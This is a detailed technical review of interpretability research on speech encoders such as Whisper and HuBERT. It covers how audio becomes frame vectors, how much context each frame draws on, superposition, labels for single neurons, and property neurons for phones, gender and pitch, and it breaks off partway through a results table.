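# Neurons and sparse features in Whisper and other audio encoders

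## How Whisper and similar models turn sound into vectors

An audio encoder is the part of a speech or sound model that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Later stages of the model turn those vectors into a transcript, a translation or a label such as "dog barking". The most widely studied encoder belongs to Whisper, a family of speech-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022. Another encoder, HuBERT, dates from 2021. Both models learned to process sound through training, which adjusted millions of numbers to improve their outputs, so no programmer specified how they should recognise a vowel or a cough. Interpretability researchers search the vectors for single components that respond to one speech sound, language, voice or noise, then change those components to see how the output changes.

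Researchers study Whisper partly because it is widely used. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, noted that one version had more than four million downloads in one month of 2024. Speech encoders also supply the audio input to large language models, and *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) describes Whisper's encoder and others like it as universal feature extractors for speech language models. In the Hugging Face copy of its code, one such system, Qwen-Audio-Chat, uses the same 30-second chunks and 20-millisecond steps as Whisper. Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, argues that this matters for safety because people who cannot interpret the representations entering the reasoning part of a model are unlikely to understand the reasoning. Reid and Sadov both worked only on Whisper, so the extension to audio-language models is an argument that neither tested.

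### From a recording to 1,500 frames

Whisper processes sound in 30-second pieces and pads anything shorter. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it prepares each piece. The audio has 16,000 samples per second, so a piece consists of 480,000 numbers. The software cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands for each window. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The logarithms of these measurements, rescaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1, form a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with 80 rows and 3,000 columns.

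The spectrogram then passes through two convolution layers, which slide small learned filters along the time axis. Each filter spans three steps. The second layer moves two steps at a time, which halves the 3,000 columns to 1,500 vectors spaced 20 milliseconds apart. Each position in this sequence is called a frame, and there are fifty frames per second. Before later layers mix in information from elsewhere, each frame depends on five spectrogram columns, or about 65 milliseconds of audio, so neighboring frames overlap. This is roughly the length of a short phoneme, a speech sound that distinguishes words, such as "p" or "b" in English.

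The encoder then adds a position code to each frame and passes the sequence through a stack of transformer blocks. The number of frames stays at 1,500 throughout. Models differ in the number of blocks and in their width, which is how many numbers describe each frame.

| Model | Encoder blocks | Width | MLP neurons per block | Parameters, whole model | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 39 million | 80 mel bands |
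| Whisper small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 244 million | 80 mel bands |
| Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | about 1,550 million | 128 mel bands |
| HuBERT BASE | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 95 million | raw waveform |

According to its model card, OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* has the same architecture as the earlier large models except for a finer spectrogram and an added token for Cantonese. Layer numbers are not comparable across model sizes, because the third block is near the end of Whisper tiny but near the beginning of large-v3. The code counts blocks from zero, so "block 2" of tiny is the third of its four.

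### From frames to text

A decoder with the same width and number of blocks as the encoder produces the transcript as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from all the previous tokens and the encoder's output vectors (*Distil-Whisper*, 2023). Those 1,500 vectors come only from the last encoder layer, and all the acoustic information in a transcript has to pass through them, so an intervention on the encoder can change the words.

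The decoder's first predictions are special tokens that specify the language (one of 99), the task (transcription or translation into English), and, optionally, that timestamps are switched off. Radford and colleagues also kept some segments without speech in the training data and trained the model to predict a no-speech token for them. The probability that the decoder assigns to this token, called the no-speech probability, is Whisper's estimate that a segment contains no speech. This estimate matters because Whisper sometimes produces fluent text unrelated to the audio, a failure that researchers call hallucination. Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone could not reliably identify silent segments, so they combined a threshold of 0.6 with a second test, whether the average log-probability of the generated text falls below −1. Aparin and colleagues nevertheless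 use the no-speech probability as a stand-in for hallucination, so their hallucination results measure changes in this probability and do not count invented words.

For recordings that do contain speech, the usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the reference is "the dog sat down" and the model outputs "the log sat", one substitution and one deletion over four words give a WER of 50%. Insertions can raise WER above 100%, and it is undefined for a recording with no words. WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors, so Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and formatting before they compare texts. On several datasets, this step alone lowered WER by as much as half. On a standard test of clearly read English audiobooks, they report a WER of 6.7%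 for Whisper tiny and 2.7% for the second large model. Tiny works well enough as a recogniser to be reasonable to study despite its size.

### What the encoders learned from

OpenAI originally trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is "weak" because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate. OpenAI filtered out many bad ones, including the output of other speech recognisers, which is often recognisable because it is entirely in capitals or lacks commas. OpenAI trained large-v3 on one million hours of weakly labelled audio and four million hours of pseudo-labelled audio, for which a model had supplied the transcripts.

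In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained a speech model without text or phoneme labels. Seven convolution layers reduce the raw waveform by a factor of 320, so at 16,000 samples per second the frames again fall 20 milliseconds apart. To create training targets, the researchers first used k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to sort short slices of audio into 100 groups by the shape of their frequency spectrum. They then blanked out spans of ten frames and trained the model to predict each missing frame's group from the surrounding sound. Only the missing frames count towards the loss. For a second round, they clustered the activations of the first model's sixth layer into 500 groups and trained again on those. The groups correlate with speech sounds.

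HuBERT BASE learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks read aloud by volunteers. (Aparin and colleagues give 60,000 hours when describing HuBERT, but that figure belongs to the larger versions, and they analyse the 960-hour checkpoint.) A comparison between Whisper and HuBERT therefore mixes the effects of at least two things, the training objective and the data. For instance, HuBERT BASE had little chance to learn about other languages, whatever its objective. A third kind of encoder, CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), learns to place a sound clip close to its written description and far from the descriptions of other clips, which suits it more to music and everyday noises than to exact words.

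### Inside a transformer block

At every frame a running vector passes through the whole stack of blocks. This is the residual stream. Each block reads it, computes something and adds the result back. In Whisper's code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, a block of the encoder amounts to two lines:

x ← x + attention(normalise(x))

x ← x + MLP(normalise(x))

Attention moves information between frames. For each frame, it computes a weight for each of the 1,500 positions and takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) works on one frame at a time. It multiplies the frame's vector by a matrix to get a hidden layer four times as wide, applies a fixed function called GELU to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron, and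 the numbers a model computes at a given layer and frame are its activations. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Its lowest possible output is about −0.17, so a Whisper neuron can have large positive activations but only slightly negative ones.

That curve makes neurons natural units to study because its effect depends on the coordinate axes. ReLU, a simpler curve, sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the rest, so it changes the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1). The axes of the hidden layer are therefore special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a privileged basis, meaning a preferred coordinate system. Training may or may not line up meaningful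 properties with its axes.

The residual stream has no such curve applied to it. Blocks read from it and write to it through matrix multiplications, so one could rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into all the matrices, and get a model that behaves nearly the same but has entirely different coordinates. In theory, then, a single coordinate of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

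In practice the symmetry is imperfect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which would not happen with randomly chosen axes. The extremes remained when they replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. When they instead rotated the vectors at every read and write during training, the stream's own coordinates looked random, and the model learned just as well. They tentatively attribute the alignment to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, because it rescales updates separately for each coordinate. OpenAI trained Whisper with a variant of Adam, so a similar partial alignment would be unsurprising there, although these experiments covered only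 language models. Either way, examining single coordinates is a reasonable way to start studying MLP neurons, but not the residual stream.

### Features, and more of them than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of which properties count as features. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds. The researchers explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

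An example with three features in two dimensions is enough to show the mechanism. The features are the sound "m", music and laughter, and their directions are (−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. We store a sound by adding the directions of the features present in it. To read a feature back, we multiply the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add the products, and set the sum to zero if it is negative.

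| Present | Stored vector | Readings for "m", music, laughter | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "m" | (−1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Music | (0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| "m" and music | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because its overlaps with the other two are negative and the cut-off sets them to zero. Two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If the three directions are the columns of a matrix W and the features are the entries of a vector x, the stored vector is Wx and the recovered one is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset, here zero. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form, some with 20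 features and five dimensions. When features were dense, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

The example also contains a polysemantic neuron. The first coordinate of the stored vector is 0.5 for both music and laughter, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. However, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough dimensions to represent the features separately. A neuron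 in Whisper that responds to two unrelated sounds is therefore consistent with superposition but does not establish it.

If features lie along tilted or overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a known label from activations, such as which phoneme a speaker is pronouncing at a given frame. A successful probe shows that the information is present at the layer it was trained on, but the rest of the model may not use it. A probe can also find only what researchers have labeled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then have to work out what each direction responds to.

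## How much of the recording each frame vector draws on

Researchers usually find out what a neuron or a direction responds to by listening to the audio at the frames where it is most active. This works only if a frame's vector mainly describes the audio at that moment. Attention could make this untrue, because it lets every frame in Whisper's encoder take in information from all 1,500. If frame 200 mostly contained information about a word from three seconds earlier, a researcher who listened to the audio at frame 200 would mislabel its features.

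The architecture allows a frame vector to draw on audio from anywhere in the recording. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) describes a 17-layer speech encoder in which information stays roughly in place for many layers, until attention in layers 14 and 15 rearranges it. For a sentence of 12 word-pieces, 12 output positions collect information from along the recording, so a frame's position no longer corresponds to its time.

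In Whisper, each frame contains a little information from distant parts of the recording even before attention, because the software rescales the spectrogram using the whole recording. The streaming version of Whisper small in *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) recomputes the spectrogram from only the audio received so far, so that later sound doesn't change earlier frames.

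### Tracing attention in Whisper tiny

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid traced attention through the four encoder layers of Whisper tiny. A layer's attention weights form a table A with 1,500 rows, one for each frame that receives information, and 1,500 columns, one for each frame that supplies it. A single layer's table misses indirect routes. Frame 300 may draw on frame 290, for example, which drew on frame 280 one layer earlier. Reid therefore combined the tables with a rule from earlier work on explaining transformers:

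R ← R + ĀR

R starts as a table in which each frame depends only on itself. Ā is the average of the attention weights after each is multiplied by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the output. The first term keeps what a frame already contained, and the second adds what it collects from other frames.

In Reid's example, the speech ended near frame 500, or 10 seconds. Each frame up to that point depended mainly on its close neighbours, while all the later frames attended back to the end of the speech. These later frames contain only padding, so a feature active there may reflect the last sounds of the speech rather than silence. This is a bigger problem with short clips. A two-second clip, the length Reid used to label neurons, fills 100 frames and leaves 1,400 of padding.

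Reid does not explain the backward attention, which may help the decoder to stop. In *NPUsper*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper hallucinates more often on short recordings without padding, typically by repeating words or phrases. Deleting the surplus words afterwards brought accuracy close to that with full padding. Padding therefore seems to add little information about the words spoken, but it helps to prevent extra ones. Neither study tested whether the backward attention produces this effect.

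### Narrowing the attention window

Reid next applied a mask that let each frame attend only to the k nearest frames on either side. She ran the model on a clip from *Hot Ones*, an interview show.

| k | Reach per layer, each side | Transcript | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings." | reference |
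| 100 | 2 s | Same as far as "hot questions", then "what feeding, eating hot wings" and an added introduction | 3 |
| 75 | 1.5 s | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings" and an added introduction | 8 |
| 50 | 1 s | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions, what leading, what leading, what are we." | 10 |
| 20 | 0.4 s | "I'm joined today" | 14 |
| 10 | 0.2 s | Empty | 14 |

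The last column counts errors the way WER does, against the 14 words of the unmasked transcript. It leaves out the added introductions, such as "I am Shana Evans" at k = 100. These may be real speech that the unmasked model missed, since the show's host is Sean Evans. Reid compared the outputs with the model's own transcript rather than a human one, so it is unclear whether they are.

Reid considers the transcript at k = 75 reasonably accurate and concludes that the encoder stores information locally. By the count above, however, that transcript has an error rate of 57%, and it has lost the name of the show. Some of these errors may occur because Whisper was trained with full attention and Reid did not retrain it with the mask, so a retrained model might do better with the same window.

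The test may also be too lenient, because the mask limits each layer separately. Information can move k frames in the first layer, another k in the second, and so on. With k = 75 and four layers, it can travel 300 frames, or six seconds, in either direction. Even a perfect transcript at k = 75 would therefore not have shown that a final-layer frame describes only the surrounding second or two. The test also used only one clip, so it cannot show how the results vary between recordings.

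In a comment on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that the damage at k = 75 proves that some attention heads attend further than that. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer, and Whisper tiny has six per layer. Reid replied in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* that about four of the six heads in each layer tolerate a mask of k = 10, while one or two per layer are less local and account for the damage. Her original claim that "encoder attention is highly localized" is therefore true of most heads but not of the encoder as a whole.

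The layers may differ as well. A later, informal analysis of Whisper tiny plotted one head per layer for one recording. Attention formed a thin diagonal in the first layer and a broader one in the next two, but in the last layer it concentrated on the early part of the sequence. *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) reports a similar shift from local to global attention in a 12-layer music model. One head is weak evidence about a whole layer, but if the pattern is general, the claim that attention is local is least secure for the last layer, the only one whose output the decoder receives. Labels based on timing would then be more reliable for features from earlier layers.

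### Deleting words from the encoder's output

Reid's other experiment tested the last layer directly. She ran the encoder on padding alone and saved its output. She then ran it on the *Hot Ones* clip, replaced some of the final vectors with the saved ones from the same positions, and let the decoder transcribe the result. Replacing frames 0–50, the first second, removed "hot ones" and left the rest of the sentence intact. Replacing frames 150–175, from 3 to 3.5 seconds, removed "hot questions".

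The second deletion changed more of the transcript than Reid describes. Her transcript goes from "celebrities" straight to "while feeding", so "answer" is missing too. The deleted half second may have included part of that word, or the decoder may have dropped the verb because it no longer had an object.

Reid infers that the decoder attends to a small window of frames for each word. Later work partly supports this. Lee and colleagues found that in the decoder's last layer, attention for content words peaks while the speaker is saying the word, but attention for punctuation is spread out. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) reports that only some of the decoder's heads line up words with audio.

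The experiment shows that the decoder could not produce those words without those frames. But the frames could also contain information about the speaker, the language or the rest of the sentence, and deleting them would not reveal it. A stricter test would insert the frames for one word into a different recording and check whether they also transferred any of this other information.

### Context in larger Whisper encoders

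In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues tested the base, small and medium versions of Whisper on French homophones such as "livre" (book) and "livres" (books), whose correct spelling depends on another word, such as "le" or "les". In 1,000 recordings, they removed this cue word's contribution to attention, layer by layer, and measured how much the frames of the ambiguous word changed. In the encoder of Whisper medium, the cue mattered little more than in an untrained model, apart from slight increases in layers 19–21 and 23–24 of 24. Silencing the cue in the audio barely reduced the model's confidence in the right spelling, but hiding the written cue from the decoder reduced it sharply. For this kind of grammar, the encoder's frames stay mostly local and the decoder supplies the context. The researchers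 also found that raw attention weights are an unreliable measure of how information moves, which is another reason for caution about the plots of Whisper tiny.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, reached a different conclusion about large-v3. They generated 700 spoken sentences in which an unexpected word replaced a similar-sounding one that fitted the context, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper made contextual errors on 153 of them. To find the source of these errors, they replaced activations inside the model with activations from white noise. They concluded that the bias toward words that fit the context arises within the encoder and can override the sound.

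The two results may be compatible. Mohebbi and colleagues kept only recordings that every model had transcribed correctly, whereas Glazer and colleagues analysed errors caused by context. The encoder may use little context when a word is clear and more when it is unclear. Large-v3 is also larger than any model Mohebbi and colleagues tested, and it may mix more context into each frame. In either case, a frame in large-v3 can apparently represent a word the speaker did not say.

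Engineers who adapt Whisper for live captions have retrained encoders with restricted attention, whereas Reid's experiment involved no retraining. *WhisperKit* (Durmus, Okan and colleagues, 2025) divided the 30-second window of large-v3-turbo, a faster relative of large-v3, into blocks and let frames attend only within their own block. After retraining, WER on clean audiobooks rose from 1.93% to 2.25% with 15-second blocks, 3.39% with 10-second blocks and 25.58% with 5-second blocks. When frames in 5-second blocks could also attend to all earlier blocks, WER was 2.32%. These results suggest that the encoder relies on more than a few isolated seconds, even after retraining. They do not translate directly into a span of context, because a frame at the edge of an isolated block has no context on one side.

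Other encoders use shorter windows. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an audio encoder that attends within two-second blocks, and the windows in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) range from one to eight seconds. A speech encoder evidently does not need 30 seconds of context to be useful, but we can infer little from this about how much of that context the original Whisper uses.

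### How one frame can hold several neighbouring sounds

*Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) gives the most direct measurements of context, taken on HuBERT. Meng, Goldwater and Tang cut away the audio outside a window around each frame and recorded how much the frame's vector changed. They also calculated how sensitive the vector is to tiny changes in the input at each other point in the recording. HuBERT BASE used about two seconds on either side, but the centre frame had most of the influence, which fell off steeply around it. Context use increased up to layer 7 and then levelled off.

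Meng and colleagues then trained a probe on layer 9 to recognise phones, the individual speech sounds. Its error rate was 11.9% with the full recording, 12.5% with all the past audio but only 0.4 seconds of future audio, and 13.7% when they also cut the past audio to two seconds. They left Whisper to future work. In small models that they trained for single tasks, predicting words required more context than predicting phones. Whisper learns to produce words, so it may well draw on more context than HuBERT does.

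Two seconds of speech contain many phones. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, investigated how one vector can represent several of them while preserving their order. They studied the large version of HuBERT and two related models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, on English sentences and on single words from 95 other languages. Both collections have hand-marked phone boundaries.

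Their first test used arithmetic on vectors from the middle frame of each phone. If the vectors represent properties such as voicing (vibration of the vocal cords), then "b" minus "d" plus "t" should be close to "p". An analogy succeeded if the result was more similar to the real "p" than other phones are on average, though less similar than two real examples of "p" are to each other. The researchers tried 236 analogies on the English data and 468 on the other languages. Some succeeded for the previous and next phones as well as the current one, especially in later layers, but almost none did for phones two places away. With plain spectrograms, only analogies about the current phone worked.

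They then computed a separate direction for each property at each position. For voicing, these are:

v(current) = average vector when the current phone is voiced − average when it is voiceless

v(previous) = average vector when the previous phone is voiced − average when it is voiceless

Across eight properties and five positions in WavLM's last layer, the directions for different positions were close to orthogonal (at right angles), so the same property can be told apart at different positions. For example, if the voicing direction is (1, 0) for the current phone and (0, 1) for the previous one, a frame contains (1, 1) when both phones are voiced and (1, 0) when only the current one is. The direction vectors were also shorter for phones farther from the current one, so nearer neighbours contributed more to the frame vector. The pattern held approximately in all three models and at every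 layer.

The positions are defined by the order of the phones rather than by fixed time intervals. Choi and colleagues examined the five frames on either side of each hand-marked boundary in the English data. The vectors in WavLM's last layer were closer to the direction for "the next phone is voiced" up to the boundary, and closer to the direction for "the current phone is voiced" after it.

This affects how researchers should label features. In the word "map", the vowel's frames may contain a component meaning "the previous phone was nasal". A feature along that direction would be active during many vowels, and someone who listened only to those frames could dismiss it as polysemantic, although it responds consistently to a preceding "m" or "n". Choi and colleagues did not test Whisper. HuBERT learned by filling in missing audio from its surroundings and Whisper did not, so Whisper may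 represent neighbouring sounds differently. Listening to a phone or two on either side of the most active frame is an easy way to check whether a feature responds to a neighbouring sound.

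## What single neurons respond to

Researchers find the sounds that activate a neuron most by running many recordings through the model, ranking them by the neuron's highest activation, and listening to those at the top. If they all contain an "m" where the activation peaks, researchers label the neuron "m". In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid applied this method to Whisper tiny with 10,000 two-second clips. She raised the volume around the frame where the neuron was most active, so listeners could pick out the sound and still hear what came before and after it.

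### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

Reid published labels for the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in block 2, the third of the model's four blocks.

| Label | Neurons | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speech sound or short syllable | 28 | 56% | "m", "w", "th", "st", "eer" |
| Several alternative speech sounds | 9 | 18% | "b/d", "e/i", "j/ch/sh", "vowels" |
| Noise | 3 | 6% | "noise", "microphone turning on" |
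| None ("N/A") | 10 | 20% | |

Of the first 50 neurons in the layer, 37 (74%) have a speech label. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so these 50 are effectively a random sample, and the share for the whole layer is probably between 60% and 84%. The labels use everyday spelling, so some are ambiguous. "C/q" is probably the phoneme "k", and "air", counted here as a syllable, could mean a rush of air.

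Several neurons often share a label. For example, three are labelled "w" and another three "I". English has about 40 phonemes, so a layer with around a thousand speech neurons could have many for each phoneme, and disabling one "w" neuron might not stop the model from recognising "w". Reid gives only three examples for the last block: "f", "said" and "way/wait". Two of these are closer to words than to phonemes, but three selected examples are not enough to show whether the last block differs from the one before it.

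### What the top examples leave out

Ten thousand two-second clips contain a million frames, so a researcher who listens to the peak frame in each of the top ten clips has checked the neuron's response to 0.001% of the frames.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that even perfect agreement among the top examples is a weak test of a label, because it does not show how often the neuron is active when the labelled thing is present. In their example, a neuron responds to three pictures of dogs and cats but not to three pictures of other animals. "Pet" and "animal" both describe every picture that activates the neuron, so both score 1 when only those pictures count. A better measure divides the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either, which gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. Reid labelled neuron 13 "vowels",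 but top examples alone cannot show whether it responds to all vowels or only some.

The top examples also depend on which recordings the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by the activation of single coordinates, or neurons, in BERT, a 2018 language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags or pockets. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%).

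These numbers may not apply to Reid's neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of BERT's final output vectors. Like residual stream coordinates, these are less likely than MLP neurons to correspond to meaningful properties. Still, Reid reports no comparison with random directions and no second listener, so her table cannot show how many of the labels would also fit a random direction.

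In 2024, Sadov built a tool that displays any neuron's strongest activations on spectrograms, and found that neurons 1 to 49 matched Reid's table. His code searches LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. Reid does not name the source of her clips, so it is unclear how different the two sets of recordings are. Sadov also knew the expected labels when he checked the neurons. In the notes to *FREUD*, the code he published as ksadov, he reports that single coordinates of the residual stream after the same block do not yield comprehensible features. This informal comparison suggests that the phonemes in Reid's table are not just a side effect of ranking clips.

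Reid labelled neuron 38, one of the fifty, "microphone turning on", whereas the notes to *FREUD* tentatively describe it as most active at the start of an exclamation. Both descriptions could fit a neuron that responds to any sudden onset of sound. The notes also mention neuron 1110, which is active before pauses where a transcript would have a comma.

### Lower activations

To check her labels, Reid also listened to clips in which the neurons were active but not at their peak. Some neurons that had seemed to respond to a single phoneme also responded to others at lower activations. Neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" in different ranges of activation, and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". Reid concluded that both neurons are polysemantic.

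Sadov repeated the test for neuron 1 and heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at lower activations. He considered this weaker evidence against the idea that each neuron responds to one sound, because all of these resemble "j". He interprets the activation as a measure of certainty that the sound is "j", with high values meaning near-certainty.

The sounds are closely related. "Ch" begins like "t" and ends like "sh", "j" is "ch" with vibrating vocal cords, and the hard "c" and "g" differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. If a polysemantic neuron is one that responds to unrelated things, neither of Reid's examples clearly qualifies. A neuron that responded to both "m" and a slamming door would be a much better example.

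But the activation might measure how much of some property a sound has, such as the hissing friction that "j", "ch", "sh" and "s" share, rather than certainty. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, found graded responses of this kind in self-supervised speech models, which learn without transcripts. Adding varying amounts of the difference between the vectors for "d" and "t" to the vector for "p" produced a continuum of voicing. They studied directions that combine many coordinates, not single neurons, and did not study Whisper.

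A clear recording of "sh" could distinguish between these two explanations. If the activation reflects certainty about "j", it should be near zero, because the sound is not "j". If the neuron measures friction, the activation should stay well above zero. Neither Reid nor Sadov ran this test.

Neuron 1 adds the same vector to the residual stream for "j" and "sh", but in different amounts, so later layers need other neurons to tell a weak "j" from an "sh".

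### Negative activations

Sadov also looked at the lowest activations. He argued that if a neuron represented "m" linearly, strongly positive values should mean that an "m" is present and strongly negative values that it is absent. But the most negative activations of neuron 0 also marked "m". The notes to *FREUD* report the same pattern for the first 50 neurons generally. In neuron 1, isolated negative values tended to fall on "s" and occasionally on "r" and "t", while values between −0.17 and −0.15 appeared just before and after strong positive peaks. Sadov considers these negative values around the peaks stronger evidence of nonlinear encoding than the mixture of sounds at lower positive values.

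There may be a simpler explanation, which Sadov does not consider. It lies in the shape of GELU, the function that turns each neuron's input into its activation:

GELU(t) = t × Φ(t)

Here t is the neuron's input, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The paper that introduced the function, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), points out that it is non-monotonic, which means that it does not always rise when its input rises. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that GELU is negative for every negative input but returns towards zero when the input is far below zero. The curve therefore has a dip:

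| Input t | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU(t) | −0.004 | −0.046 | −0.159 | −0.170 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |

Suppose that neuron 1 has an input of about −3 during most sounds and +3 during a "j". When the "j" begins, the input climbs from −3 to +3, and the output dips to about −0.17 before it rises. The same happens in reverse when the "j" ends. Outputs between −0.17 and −0.15 correspond to inputs between about −1.1 and −0.5. With one frame every 20 milliseconds, some transitions would skip this range, but many would have a frame within it.

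On this account, the most negative output comes from an intermediate input to GELU, produced by sounds such as the edge of an "m" or one that partly resembles it, while sounds unlike "m" give an output near zero. Both of Sadov's observations would then be compatible with a neuron whose input tracks one sound linearly. The explanation assumes that the input is usually well below −0.75, which he did not measure. Ranking frames by the input to GELU instead of its output would test this. If the explanation is right, the lowest-ranked frames should contain no "m".

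### Neurons for phones, gender and pitch

Listening to clips is slow and relies on one person's hearing. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, instead counted how often neurons were active during speech that already had labels. They worked mainly on MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input and has 3,072 neurons per layer. Their procedure has four steps:

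1. At each frame, rank the layer's neurons by the size of their activations, ignoring the sign, and count the top 1% (about 31 neurons) as active.
2. For each of 39 English phones, find the neurons that are active in more than 1% of its frames, which is the rate expected by chance.
3. Divide the speech into groups, such as male and female speakers, and keep the neurons that pass step 2 for at least 80% of the phones in a group.
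4. Remove any neuron that qualifies for more than one group.

The neurons that remain for a group are called its group neurons, and the group neurons from all the groups together are called the property neurons. The phone groups were vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants, and the pitch groups were three ranges with boundaries at about 129 and 180 hertz. Step 4 removes any neuron that is active during nearly all speech, because it qualifies for every group.

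The definition of a "female neuron" is looser than the name suggests. A neuron can pass step 2 for a phone even if it is inactive in 98% of that phone's frames. Step 3 also has a sharp cut-off, so a neuron that passes for 32 of the 39 phones in women's speech and 31 in men's counts as a female neuron, because only 32 is above 80%.

Lin and colleagues found that phones formed clear groups in every layer, most clearly in the eighth. Gender and pitch formed tight groups only in the first two layers and the last, and the middle layers had far fewer neurons for them. Property neurons made up a small part of the first layer's 3,072 neurons. In one experiment, the researchers removed about 80% of the model's neurons, keeping only the property neurons. This left an average of roughly 600 per layer, including neurons for individual phones.

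The middle layers can carry information about pitch even though Lin and colleagues found few pitch neurons there. Lin and colleagues defined their pitch ranges in hertz and used the same ranges for every speaker. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) used probes on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 to compare this absolute pitch with pitch relative to the speaker's own range. The probes recovered absolute pitch most easily from the lowest layers. Relative pitch was available throughout, with a mild peak in the fifth layer of wav2vec 2.0 and the seventh of HuBERT. The middle layers could therefore contain neurons for relative pitch that Lin and colleagues did not count.

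Gender and pitch neurons overlapped more than those for other pairs of properties. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable because a speaker's gender helps predict their average pitch. Some "gender neurons" may therefore simply respond to low or high voices. Comparing men and women who speak at the same pitch would help separate responses to gender from responses to pitch.

### Removing property neurons

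To test whether the model uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned MelHuBERT to identify speakers. They then set the output vectors of the neurons in the male or female group to zero, so that they no longer added anything to the residual stream.

| Neurons erased | Rise in error rate, male speakers | Rise in error rate, female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
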